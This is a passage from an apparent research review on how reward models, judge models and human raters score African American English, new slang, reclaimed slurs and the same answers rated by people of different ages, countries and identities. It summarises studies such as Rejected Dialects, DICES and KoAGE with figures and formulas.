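Covert prejudice also appears in newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. The ratings favoured the mainstream versions, and the gap generally grew when a model saw both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by about 52%, but the gap did not consistently grow in additional Llama models. Raters and judge models often see two answers side by side, so they may be working in the condition that tends to widen the gap.

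These effects are easy to overstate. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models in housing scenarios and, as a control, replaced the dialect statement with a trivial preference such as liking red or liking blue. Dialect moved the scores only modestly more than the trivial preferences did.

### Seventeen reward models

Unlike those experiments, *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used reward models to score answers. It tested 17 models with about 2 to 20 billion parameters. Twelve output a score directly. The other five are assistants trained directly on preference pairs, and their score is the log-ratio described in the previous section, which measures how much that training raised an answer's probability.

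The main test material came from RewardBench, where each example has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. The researchers removed examples containing code and used software to convert the remaining 1,843 to African American English. Ten rules changed the grammar, and ten changed the spelling to suggest pronunciation. The researchers then ran three tests.

The first test was whether each model still scored the better answer higher. Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by 1 to 7 percentage points, with an average of 4. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. The most accurate model fell from 89% to 85%.

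In the second test, the researchers compared scores for the two versions of the same text. Every model scored the mainstream version higher, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) from 0.44 to 1.03.

The third test kept the prompt in African American English and changed only the dialect of the answer. Again, all 17 models scored the mainstream answer higher, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85. They did the same when the prompt was in mainstream English. An assistant trained on these scores would learn to answer in mainstream English however the user writes. Whether this is a fault depends partly on what users want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used mainstream English.

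They suggest that the models do worse partly because their training data contains little of the dialect. A classifier that estimates how closely a text resembles African American English scored the public preference datasets behind these models at 5% to 8% on average and real tweets in the dialect at 39%.

### When software writes the dialect

One RewardBench prompt is to calculate 45 divided by 9. The software turned the correct answer into "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", and one reward model gave a higher score to the wrong answer, "22.5". Elsewhere, it turned "euthanize" into "ufenize" and "diversity" into "divusity". Lower scores for such text might be due to the dialect, but they might equally be due to bad spelling or lost meaning.

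Speakers of the dialect had approved the grammar rules, and linguistics students who spoke it had rated the respelled social media posts 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. On the dialect classifier, the converted answers still scored much closer to white Americans' English (about 59%) than to African American English (10%). Mire and colleagues did not include mainstream text with a similar number of random misspellings, which would have been a helpful control.

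They repeated the second test on 2,365 pairs written by people, mostly the tweets that Hofmann and colleagues had used, and the uniform preference for mainstream English disappeared. Six models scored the mainstream versions significantly higher, nine scored the dialect versions significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. The average effect size fell from 0.68 on the converted text to −0.07, which very slightly favours the dialect. The three largest preferences for the dialect came from assistants trained directly on preference pairs. Of the 12 models that output a score directly, five favoured mainstream English, five favoured the dialect, and two showed no significant difference.

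Mire and colleagues put more weight on the converted RewardBench examples because tweets scored with an empty prompt are unlike anything in a preference dataset. This is a fair concern, but the human-written tweet pairs are probably better evidence on the narrower question of whether the dialect itself lowers a score, since they contain the dialect as people write it.

Better translation software does not remove the problem completely. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023), the source of 346 of the human-written pairs, also tested machine translations. GPT-4 removed a swear word that a human rewriter had kept, writing "That situation is crazy". Another model changed "supposed to protect us" to "trying to protect us", which loses the complaint that a duty was broken. If a translator removes swearing from only one side of a pair, a reward model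 may score that side higher for reasons that have little to do with dialect.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes a way to check for translation errors. The researchers had a language model translate 17,479 tweets from African American English into mainstream English and back. They asked six other models to label each version as positive, negative or neutral. To limit the effect of translation errors, they kept only tweets that had the same label before and after the round trip and whose back-translations had sounded natural to native speakers. The mainstream English version still got a different label for 13% to 48% of these tweets, depending on the model. Translation errors therefore explained only a small part of the disagreement. The check could still miss a change of tone that the translator introduces in the first translation and reverses in the second.

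Asking speakers whether a text sounds right is useful but also has limits. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black American annotators agreed that a model's continuations of tweets sounded like something a Black American might say, but they tended to disagree that the real tweets did. Generated text can apparently match people's idea of a dialect better than real examples do.

### Changing the dialect of the question

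Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The texts were about 1,200 reasoning problems that speakers of African American English had rewritten in the dialect. Yang attached the same correct answer to both versions of each problem and subtracted one score from the other:

gap = score with the mainstream question − score with the dialect question.

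A model that responded only to meaning would have an average gap of zero. Eight of the ten models had a gap significantly different from zero, but they disagreed on its direction. Five gave higher scores with the mainstream question and three with the dialect question. The direction also depended on the task:

| Task | Average gap across ten models | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 | mainstream |
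| Mathematics | +0.04 | no significant difference |
| Logic | −0.08 | dialect |
| Planning | −0.14 | dialect |

All four effects are small, with Cohen's d no larger than 0.25. The averages also combine raw scores from models that use very different scales, so the models with the widest range of scores affect the averages most.

Instruction tuning could also reverse the direction of the gap. A reward model that the Allen Institute for AI built on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of +0.41, while one it built on the instruction-tuned version had a gap of −0.19. Like the differences between Gemma and Llama, this suggests that a reward model's starting point affects its scores, although here the starting points are two versions of the same model.

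Gaps of this kind may be unstable because only score differences between answers to the same prompt matter in training. A reward model could add ten points to every answer to a dialect question without fitting its data any worse or changing the assistant. Yang's gaps show that the question's dialect affects the score, but lower scores for all answers to dialect questions would not by themselves lead to worse answers. The ranking of answers would have to change, and Yang's test could not measure that because it had only one answer per question.

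In another part of the same study, eight language models did solve fewer problems when the questions were in African American English, by 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points. People had rewritten these questions, so garbled spelling is a much less likely explanation than in the RewardBench test. This makes it more plausible that some of the accuracy loss in Mire and colleagues' reward models was also due to dialect.

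### Why the two studies disagree

| | Mire and colleagues | Yang |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models | 17, about 2 to 20 billion parameters | 10, with 3 to 70 billion parameters |
| Source of the dialect text | software, plus a set written by people | people |
| Text that changes dialect | answers, and in some tests prompts | questions only |
| Models scoring mainstream English significantly higher | 17 of 17 on converted text, 6 of 17 on human-written text | 5 of 10 |
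| Models scoring the dialect significantly higher | none on converted text, 9 of 17 on human-written text | 3 of 10 |

The source of the text probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Both found mixed results with human-written text. In Mire and colleagues' study, the same 17 models were unanimous on converted pairs but divided on human-written ones. The subject matter and prompts also differed between the two sets of pairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the source, but it shows that results can become mixed without a change of models.

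Yang never scored an answer written in dialect, so the results do not count against the finding that reward models steer assistants towards mainstream English. But that finding rests entirely on converted text and could shrink or disappear with better text. No reward model appears in both studies, so the models themselves may also differ. To settle the matter, researchers would need answers to ordinary prompts, written by speakers in both dialects, which Mire and colleagues recommend collecting.

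### Single words and whole passages

Yang also scored single tokens, using the "greatest thing ever" prompt from the exhaustive token search. The tokens came from three collections of paired texts. Some, such as "wanna" and "lil", appeared only in the dialect half of a collection, and the others, such as "Calculate" and "regardless", appeared only in the mainstream half.

The dialect tokens scored higher by an average of 0.55 points (about 0.27 standard deviations) across African American English and four other varieties, and by 0.50 points (0.24 standard deviations) for African American English alone. Nine of the ten models showed this pattern, and the tenth showed almost no difference. One of the nine, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Qwen 3, scored the dialect tokens 0.40 standard deviations higher but had the largest penalty for whole questions in dialect, at 0.48 points.

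Yang concludes that the models respond to context rather than to the words themselves. This may be right, but the two groups of tokens also differ in meaning. For example, "regardless" is a strange answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, whatever one's attitude toward mainstream English. Some tokens are only pieces of unusual spellings. The total of more than 800,000 scores makes the result look more certain than it is, because it counts the same tokens once for each of the ten models.

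Even with well-matched words, a single-token test would miss much of the dialect. The "be" in "he be working" is the same token as the "be" in "he will be working", so no list of tokens can distinguish the two uses. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, all six language models showed the strongest preference for mainstream English when tested on constructions such as "ain't nobody", ahead of distinctive words and verb forms. A model can therefore score a dialect's vocabulary high and its grammar low.

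The same caution applies to words whose connotations are changing. A token search shows how a reward model scores "woke" as a complete answer to an odd question, but not how it scores a paragraph that calls a charity "woke". Only the second kind of score is likely to affect how an assistant writes. To measure it, researchers would have to score ordinary answers that differ only in that word.

"Woke" was a word in African American English before it spread to other speakers. Neither Mire and colleagues nor Yang tested whether a word's score changes when the word moves from the dialect into general slang. Yang's examples show why this would be hard to test with a list of tokens. "Wanna" and "lil" appear only on the dialect side of a collection, but people of many backgrounds use both in casual writing, so a high score might reflect a preference for informal English that is unrelated to Black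 speakers.

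## New slang read by teenagers, adults and language models

Slang is informal vocabulary used by a group, often a generation. A rater or judge model from outside the group may read a slang word literally or in an older sense, and so label the text for something the writer did not mean. Most of the studies below compare people or models at a single date. The exceptions are a comparison of tweets from 2010 and 2020 and a test that sorts new Korean words by the year they appeared.

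### One hundred expressions from Generation Alpha

*Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) examines who understands the slang of Generation Alpha, people born between 2010 and 2024. The researchers collected 100 expressions from gaming platforms, social media and video sites, and held focus groups with 24 people aged 11 to 14 to learn how the expressions were used. They then tested 24 people of that age, 18 parents, 12 professional content moderators and four language models.

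Understanding had three parts. Basic meaning was whether someone could explain the expression, context was whether they knew how its meaning varies between settings, and safety was whether they recognised harmful uses, such as a hidden insult. The scores are rounded to whole percentages:

| Group | Basic meaning | Context | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young people | 98 | 96 | 92 |
| Parents | 68 | 42 | 35 |
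| Moderators | 72 | 45 | 38 |
| GPT-4 | 64 | 52 | 38 |
| Claude | 68 | 56 | 42 |
| Gemini | 62 | 49 | 36 |
| Llama 3 | 58 | 42 | 33 |

The models did about as well as the adults, and three of them did better on context. They identified 66% to 76% of direct risks (open insults) but only 38% to 49% of masked ones.

The young people's near-perfect scores call for some caution. Mehta and Giunchiglia marked the models' answers against meanings that Generation Alpha participants had validated. They report 24 participants in both the focus groups and the test, and describe the test group as a stratified sample. But according to 404 Media's *AI Models And Parents Don’t Understand ‘Let Him Cook’*, Mehta, who was about to start ninth grade, recruited 24 of her friends to create the set of expressions. If the same friends helped choose the expressions, settled their meanings and took the test, their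 98% score partly measures how consistently they applied their own definitions.

The groups also did different tasks. The young people explained expressions with the help of screenshots, the parents filled in an online questionnaire, and the moderators judged standard test cases. The models received each expression without any surrounding conversation, in a prompt that labelled it as Generation Alpha slang. A gap between two groups could therefore come partly from the task. With 12 moderators and 18 parents, the differences of three or four points between them mean very little.

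A gap of more than 50 points between children and adults on safety is harder to explain away. Its direction is very likely right, but its size is much less certain. The 100 expressions are not a random sample of what children write to each other, so the parents' 35% does not support 404 Media's suggestion that parents would notice about a third of the bullying in their child's comments. All four models are also now old.

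### "Let him cook"

"Let him cook" means roughly "leave him to it, he knows what he's doing". Mehta and Giunchiglia give two gaming conversations that use it. In the first, it is praise for a streamer who is very good at building, and one player predicts that he will win the tournament. In the second, a player scoffs at someone who thinks he can beat him one-on-one. A friend replies "let him cook" with a laugh, inviting everyone to watch the challenger fail. The player predicts that the challenger will lose, and the friend answers with three skull emojis.

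Suppose a company asks raters whether the second conversation is friendly or hostile. A rater who doesn't know the slang sense might take the phrase as a stray remark about food and mark the conversation harmless. One who knows only the encouraging sense would mark it friendly, while one who knows the ironic use would mark it hostile.

Raters can make the same mistake when labeling a preference pair. Suppose a user pastes in the conversation and asks whether these people are being nice. One answer calls the reply supportive and the other calls it mockery. A rater who misses the irony picks the first answer, and a reward model trained on many such choices would learn to prefer the misreading. Hiring more raters who also miss the irony would not help.

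An attentive adult could probably work out the tone from the skulls. Other cases have fewer clues. "You ate that up" is praise for a job well done, but the study includes an example where it is used to harass someone, and the only clues before a third user joins in are "ig" ("I guess") and a skull.

Unfamiliar slang can also make a labelling model err mainly by missing relevant posts. In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026), researchers altered tweets to imitate newly emerged drug slang. Four models then missed many more of the tweets about opioids, but at least 92% of the tweets they flagged were still about opioids. A moderation system with this pattern would let through more harmful posts as slang changed, while its false alarms stayed rare.

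### How slang changes

Slang can turn from praise into an insult within a few years. According to Merriam-Webster's *Skibidi, Mog & More*, Generation Z used "bop" to mean a catchy song, but the next generation, Alpha, uses it as an offensive term for someone, usually a young woman, whom they consider promiscuous. Mehta and Giunchiglia list "bop" among the innocent-looking words that can hide bullying.

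It is not clear how typical this is. Keidar, Opedal and colleagues (2022), in *Slangvolution*, compared 100 slang words with 100 other English words, using about 170,000 tweets from 2010 and 2020. Using a separate vector for each occurrence of a word, they measured the change in meaning as

change = average distance between a 2010 vector and a 2020 vector, over all such pairs.

For frequency they used

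shift = log(frequency in 2020 / frequency in 2010),

after correcting for the growth of Twitter. A word that kept its share of tweets has a shift of zero.

The slang words changed less in meaning than the other words, with an average score of 0.56 against 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. They changed more in frequency, and had both the largest rises and the largest falls. The average frequency shift was −0.49 for slang and +0.53 for the other words. If these are natural logarithms, a typical slang word fell to about 62% of its earlier frequency, while a typical other word rose to about 170%. "Duckface", a pouting expression in photos, kept its meaning but largely fell out of use.

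The result for meaning is the weaker of the two. "Anticlockwise" received the highest change score, which suggests that the scores are quite noisy. The average distance is also large for any word with several unrelated senses, even if none of them has changed, and the non-slang words had more senses (an average of 3.1, against 2.1 for slang). However, Keidar and colleagues checked this in a causal analysis and found no separate effect of the number of senses.

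The main comparison left out words with both slang and ordinary senses, such as "tool", and this is a more serious limitation for studying connotation drift. The same rule would exclude "cook" and the first section's example, "wicked". The comparison of meaning also required at least 150 tweets from each year, so it could not include a word coined after 2010. The finding applies to established slang words and provides little evidence about old words that acquire a new slang sense. Mehta and Giunchiglia, by contrast, report an average of two to three new meanings a month, but do not show how they counted them.

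Changes in frequency alone could matter, because a reward model that favours common words might score a slang word higher once it has spread. This is an inference, since Keidar and colleagues did not test reward models. The effect would probably be slower for a word going out of fashion, because pretraining text usually covers many years and still contains a word that was popular in 2012 long after people stop using it.

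### The lag behind a training cutoff

A base model's training text ends at a cutoff date, and the finished model comes out months later. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) lists both dates for 12 models. The gap ranges from two months for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 18 months for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a median of seven. Models then stay in use for some time, so a judge model can easily be a year or more behind the slang it reads.

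Asking a model for its knowledge cutoff is a poor way to find out how far behind it is. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the cutoff dates that developers publish with the models' own answers and with measured boundaries in their knowledge. For Claude Sonnet 4, the developer's date was January 2025 and the model's answer was April 2024. The test found boundaries at February 2023 and December 2024, so the developer's date was much closer to the later boundary than the model's answer was.

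Researchers have only recently begun to relate a model's knowledge of new words to its cutoff date. In *NEO-BENCH* (2024), Zheng, Ritter and Xu tested models on about 2,500 new English words. The models had to predict text containing the words, fill in blanks, write definitions and translate, but the benchmark did not separate words from before and after each model's cutoff. Kim and colleagues made that separation for 4,271 Korean words and 21 models. Given a word alone, the 13 proprietary models correctly defined 34.7% of words from before their cutoffs and 11.1% of later ones. Some correct answers for later words are expected, because a reader can guess the meaning of some compounds from their parts.

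The lag starts well before the official cutoff. In a closer analysis of five models, each could define only 13% to 30% of the words that first appeared in its own cutoff year. People write little about a word when it is new. In the researchers' text collection, words up to a year old at the cutoff appeared in a median of six documents, compared with 14 for words at least five years old. Age still made a difference after the researchers controlled for the number of mentions.

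Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *KoNeoBench*, also conclude that the cutoff is only part of the problem. They tested nine models on 1,785 Korean words from newspapers. Although most of the models came out after a large share of the words had appeared, average scores on most tasks were only about 30 to 50 out of 100. The researchers suggest that the words may be too rare in the training text.

### Example sentences, definitions and web search

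If a model doesn't know a word, a developer can add information about it to the prompt or let the model look it up. Kim and colleagues compared giving models an example sentence with letting them search the web, using 46 words that appeared after all three models' cutoffs. The table shows how many words each model defined correctly.

| Model | Word alone | One example sentence | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
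| GPT-5.6 sol | 22% | 41% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 41% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 15% | 17% | 52% |

Search helped most, but for nine of the 46 words, no model gave a full definition even with search. Many of the answers that were not fully right were partly right. With search, only 6% of GPT-5.6 sol's answers and 15% of Claude Sonnet 5's were entirely wrong, compared with 31% of the Gemini model's.

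These are all new word forms, probably the easiest case for search. Nearly every result for "skibidi" will be about the slang, whereas a search for "cook" will mostly return recipes. Kim and colleagues left out new senses of old words because those senses are hard to date.

*CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) includes 850 new senses among its 4,759 Chinese expressions. One is the phrase for "fish farming", which now also means keeping several romantic prospects at once. GPT-5.1 correctly defined 55% of the new senses from the word alone. When it saw four sentences and had to choose the one that used the new sense, it was right 96% of the time. This second task may be easier than it looks, because the other three sentences all used the ordinary meaning and a model could pick the odd one out without knowing the new sense. The paper also tested whether examples in the prompt would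 help with 1,058 expressions of all kinds that three leading models had failed to define. Up to three examples solved many of them but left a noticeable share wrong.

Results for English slang are more encouraging. Denitto and Savoldi (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, tested models on queer slang and checked 200 of the definitions by hand. When the prompt contained only the term, 70% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's definitions and 64% of Llama 4 Scout's were correct. When it also included an example sentence and said that the term was queer slang, 100% and 90% were correct. Without that help, the models tended to give the everyday meaning of words such as "bear". Ishita and Mamidi (2025), in *The Evolution of Gen Alpha Slang*, found a similar tendency in four translation systems, whose most common error was to translate slang literally. A judge model reading a real conversation has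 the surrounding sentence but isn't told that it contains slang, so its performance might fall between these two conditions.

There is less evidence on whether definitions in the prompt help. Kim and colleagues gave models the correct definition of a word and asked how the word had been formed, for instance by blending or abbreviation. For the proprietary models, the definition raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points for words from after the cutoff and by 3.3 for older words. They suggest that a model's existing analysis of a familiar word is hard to correct. The task did not test connotations, but if they behave the same way, a note that "bop" is now an insult would affect a judge model less than a definition of a word it had never seen.

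### Misunderstanding a word and disliking it

A model may understand slang and still mark it down. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two models used as graders penalised informal language more than any other style in mathematics, programming and essays. The penalty persisted even when the prompt included an instruction not to apply it. The paper's plausible but unconfirmed explanation is that informal writing often appears beside low-quality content in training text.

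The Gen Alpha scores are about something else. A parent who misses the mockery in "let him cook" does not approve of mockery, and would probably change the label after an explanation. A grader who lowers a mark because the correct answer sounds casual has a preference against that way of writing. Only the preference is a tilt in values, but both can lead to a lower score or a wrong label. (Age can also affect how people rate safety when they all understand the words.)

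A judge model may give slang answers lower scores because it misunderstands the slang, or it may score them lower even when it understands them. To tell which, a developer could first ask the judge to explain each slang expression in its sentence. The developer could then compare its scores for the slang version and a plain version with the same meaning, grouping the cases by whether the judge explained the slang correctly. Suppose slang answers score one point lower on average. If the gap is 0.2 points in the 60% of cases that the judge understands and 2.2 points in the other 40%, misunderstanding probably accounts for most of the average gap, and web search might help. If the gap is one point in both groups, looking words up is unlikely to change much. The comparison would be imperfect because the words a judge understands are likely to be the more common ones, and it may score them higher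 for that reason.

The explanation also has to cover more than the literal meaning. Some definitions that Denitto and Savoldi examined gave the core meaning but left out that a community had reclaimed the term, or that it could be hurtful when outsiders used it. A judge model with that gap would pass a simple vocabulary test but could still mistake an insult for a friendly remark. The developer should also ask who is speaking to whom, and whether the person addressed would be pleased.

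## The same answers rated by people of different ages, countries and identities

Raters who understand every word of an answer may still disagree about whether it is acceptable. If their disagreements correlate with age, country or identity, hiring different raters can change the labels, as in the first section's example of "soft" in two Reddit forums. The studies below compare groups at a single point in time. They can show how much the make-up of a rater pool could affect the labels, but not how often it has done so in practice.

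### One hundred and four raters per conversation

Most labelling projects ask three to five people to judge each item, which is too few to compare groups. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. The people who wrote the conversations had tried to provoke unsafe replies from the chatbot. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in twelve groups, which combined three age bands (Generation Z, millennials, and Generation X or older) with four ethnic categories (Asian, Black, Latine and White). They later dropped 19 raters for careless work, leaving 104. A companion set has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from a pool of 173 people in the United States and India.

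Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" counted as an "unsafe" rating for the conversation. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and the rest were "unsure". Safety experts also labelled all 350 conversations. Their labels differed from the ordinary raters' majority rating in 34% of cases, and in most of those the expert chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe".

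In one conversation from *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, including 70% of the 23 Black raters but only 36% of the 25 White raters. With only the White raters, there would have been no majority for "unsafe". Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racist violence against Black Americans explains the difference. They picked this conversation as an illustration, so the gap is probably larger than usual.

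### Which group differences held up

To find out which differences were systematic, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, measured how well members of a group agreed with each other and with everyone else. Their measure of agreement within a group was Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. A similar measure compares pairs of raters from different groups. Dividing alpha by this measure gives a ratio that is above 1 if members of a group agree more with each other than with outsiders. To test whether a ratio could be due to chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters and counted how often the shuffled data produced a result as extreme.

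Neither age nor gender had a significant effect by itself. Among the ethnic groups, only Latine raters had a ratio significantly different from 1 (1.14). The clearer differences appeared when the researchers combined ethnicity with gender:

| Group | Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
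| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Only the ratio for the nine White men remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. They agreed with each other partly because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". The ratio does not show this preference because it measures only cohesion.

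Homan and colleagues modelled the ratings themselves, using both sets of conversations and 252 raters. They too found no clear effect of ethnicity or gender alone, but strong effects of the two combined. East Asian women were much less likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and South Asian women were more likely. If the Asian women in the table included both groups, this may help explain why they agreed so little with each other.

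The evidence on age is much less clear. Homan and colleagues report a strong age effect, but older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings according to their text and fewer "unsafe" ones according to a figure caption. The two papers on the 350 conversations also give different age counts for the same 104 raters, with 49 members of Generation Z in one and 34 in the other. DICES is therefore a poor basis for claims about how safety ratings change with age.

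Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the same method to 4,554 social media posts that 4,309 people in eight world regions had rated for offensiveness. This time region did matter, and raters in six of the eight regions agreed significantly more with each other than with outsiders, with ratios between 1.15 and 1.36. Age also mattered, but less, with a ratio of 1.07 for raters aged 18 to 30. The traits that divide raters evidently depend on what they are judging.

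### How much of the variation demographics explain

Raters in DICES disagreed a great deal even within the most cohesive groups. Latine women had the highest agreement within a group, at 0.238, and their agreement with everyone else was 0.199. The difference is about 0.04, while 0.238 is 0.76 below perfect agreement. Knowing that two raters belong to the same group is little help in predicting whether they will choose the same label.

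*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that rater demographics explained less than 8% of the variation in whether tweets were labelled sexist. Differences between the tweets accounted for 92%, and the remaining 8% included both demographic effects and unexplained variation. Age and gender had no significant effect, but ethnicity did. Compared with White raters, Black raters had 5.5 times the odds of calling a tweet sexist, and Latino raters had about half the odds.

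An odds ratio of 5.5 is compatible with a share below 8% because most tweets are probably not close calls. If White raters call a tweet sexist 2% of the time, 5.5 times the odds gives about 10% for the other group, and large majorities of both groups still say "not sexist". If the rate among White raters is 30%, the same odds ratio gives 70%, and the two groups' majorities disagree. A group difference can therefore decide borderline cases while explaining little of the total variation. Phrases whose connotations are changing are likely to be among those borderline cases.

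The DICES model gives no comparable figure. Demographic traits and the phase of data collection together accounted for about 28% of the variation in ratings, but phase had the largest effect, and the last phase used different conversations. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, concludes that demographics matter mainly in socially charged tasks and do not consistently explain differences in tasks such as labelling sentiment. It also warns against predicting an individual's labels from a group average.

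### Preferences in five countries

In DICES, raters judged whether replies were safe, but reward models usually learn from which answers people prefer. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) covers preferences and, like DICES, records rater backgrounds. It links the ratings of 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers to a detailed profile of each person. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), which reuses the data to adapt models to individuals, participants from 75 countries wrote their own opening prompts and rated up to four answers on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Because participants wrote their own prompts, a difference in ratings between two countries could come from the prompts as well as the raters.

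Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* by showing people the same prompts. They surveyed 15,000 adults, in nationally representative samples of 3,000 from each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a speech, and chose among four answers. One was a Llama model's default answer, and the researchers had selected the other three to express two opposing values and a balance between them.

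Most of the prompts contrasted either traditional values, such as religion and family authority, with secular ones, or "survival" values (economic and physical security) with "self-expression" values (autonomy and diversity). The researchers scored the chosen answers 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's scores. People varied widely within each country, but the five countries' distributions looked much alike. This is surprising because the two contrasts were developed to explain differences between countries in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suspect that everyday prompts bring out national differences less than questions about God or abortion do.

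The countries did differ in how often people chose the Llama model's default answer, but the main analysis left those cases out. People chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Values, writing style and translation could each have contributed. If a developer hired more raters in India and fewer in the United States, approval of the default answers might therefore fall, even if the two countries had the same mix of values.

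Zhang and colleagues also released a preference dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can study how raters disagree, as they can with DICES for safety ratings.

### Reclaimed slurs

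A reclaimed slur, such as "queer", is an insult that members of the targeted group have begun to use for themselves, often with pride or affection. Reclamation improves a word's connotation, but often only among some speakers, so the same sentence can be friendly from a member of the group and hostile from an outsider.

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, measured how raters' assumptions about a writer's identity affect their judgements of harm. They took 109 tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles and replaced the slur in each with a series of other slurs. Six transgender or non-binary raters labelled 15.5% of the resulting sentences harmful when they assumed that the author belonged to the group the slur targets, and 82.4% when they assumed that the author did not.

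The instructions probably account for part of this gap. Nine of the eleven criteria for harm, including using a slur "in a pejorative way", applied only to authors outside the group, so a rater who followed the criteria closely would have produced a gap regardless of their own feelings about the words. All six raters were transgender or non-binary, so the experiment shows the effect of the author's identity but not the rater's.

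Goyal and colleagues (2022), cited by Aroyo and colleagues, found that toxicity ratings by African American and LGBTQ raters differed significantly from those of people who belonged to neither group. In a study of 17,280 raters cited by Homan and colleagues, LGBTQ raters were more likely than others to call posts toxic. People from a targeted group are therefore not always more lenient than outsiders. They might tolerate a reclaimed slur from a friend and still be stricter about most insults.

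Members of the same group can also disagree with each other. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected 300 posts containing a slur against Black people, gay people or women, and asked 21 members of the targeted communities to label them. Raters said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post, first assuming that its author belonged to the targeted group and then assuming that the author did not. Agreement was low, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.17 and 0.20 for authors inside the group and between −0.06 and 0.25 for authors outside it. The researchers had recruited through professional networks for people in AI, so the raters disagreed despite working in similar fields.

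Dorn and colleagues report much higher agreement (0.76 on a related scale). Their raters had a detailed definition of harm and judged sentences the researchers had selected as probably not derogatory, while Chance and colleagues gave no training and asked what each person wanted. The higher agreement may therefore reflect shared instructions more than a shared view in the community. Both studies are small, with six to nine people for each slur in the later one.

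Automated systems tend to react to the slur itself. In Dorn and colleagues' data, the choice of slur explained at most 5% of the variation in the human labels. It explained at least 19% of the variation in the scores of three now-old language models when the prompt did not identify the author. Chance and colleagues tested Perspective API, a Google tool that scores text for toxicity. For the slur against Black people, its score differed from the share of raters who would report the post by an average of 0.42 when raters imagined a Black author and 0.14 when they imagined anyone else. Perspective API receives only the text, so it cannot score the same sentence differently depending on who wrote it, and neither can a reward model that receives only the text.

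Reclamation is also still changing how words are used. Two people Chance and colleagues interviewed about the slur against women had noticed that older speakers use it mainly as an insult, while younger speakers more often reclaim it. Other terms could change in the same way. The original sources for *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, describe about 15% of its terms as slurs or as derogatory or potentially offensive.

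### A changed label without a changed mind

Suppose that raters under 25 approve of a phrase 70% of the time and older raters 45% of the time. If s is the share of under-25s in the pool, then

overall approval = s × 70% + (1 − s) × 45%.

When under-25s make up 30% of the pool, approval is 52.5% and the majority label is "acceptable". If their share falls to 10%, approval drops to 47.5% and the majority label becomes "unacceptable", although no rater has changed their opinion. The label changes when their share falls below 20%.

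With only five raters per item, the change would be harder to see. A majority of five randomly chosen raters would approve about 55% of the time before the change and 45% afterwards, so many individual labels would stay the same. Training can still magnify the difference. If "approval" means preferring an answer with the phrase to one without it, the formulas from the first section apply, in which β multiplies the reward and a larger β gives raters' preferences more influence. With β = 10, training on the first pool multiplies the odds of the phrase by (0.525/0.475)^10, or about 2.7, and training on the second pool divides them by the same amount. An assistant that initially used the phrase in 10% of its answers would then use it in about 23% or about 4%, respectively.

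A change in the rater pool can also hide real drift from the developer. Suppose under-25s' approval of the phrase drops from 70% to 60% while their share of the pool grows from 30% to 50%, and older raters' approval stays at 45%. Overall approval is then 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 45% = 52.5%, the same as before.

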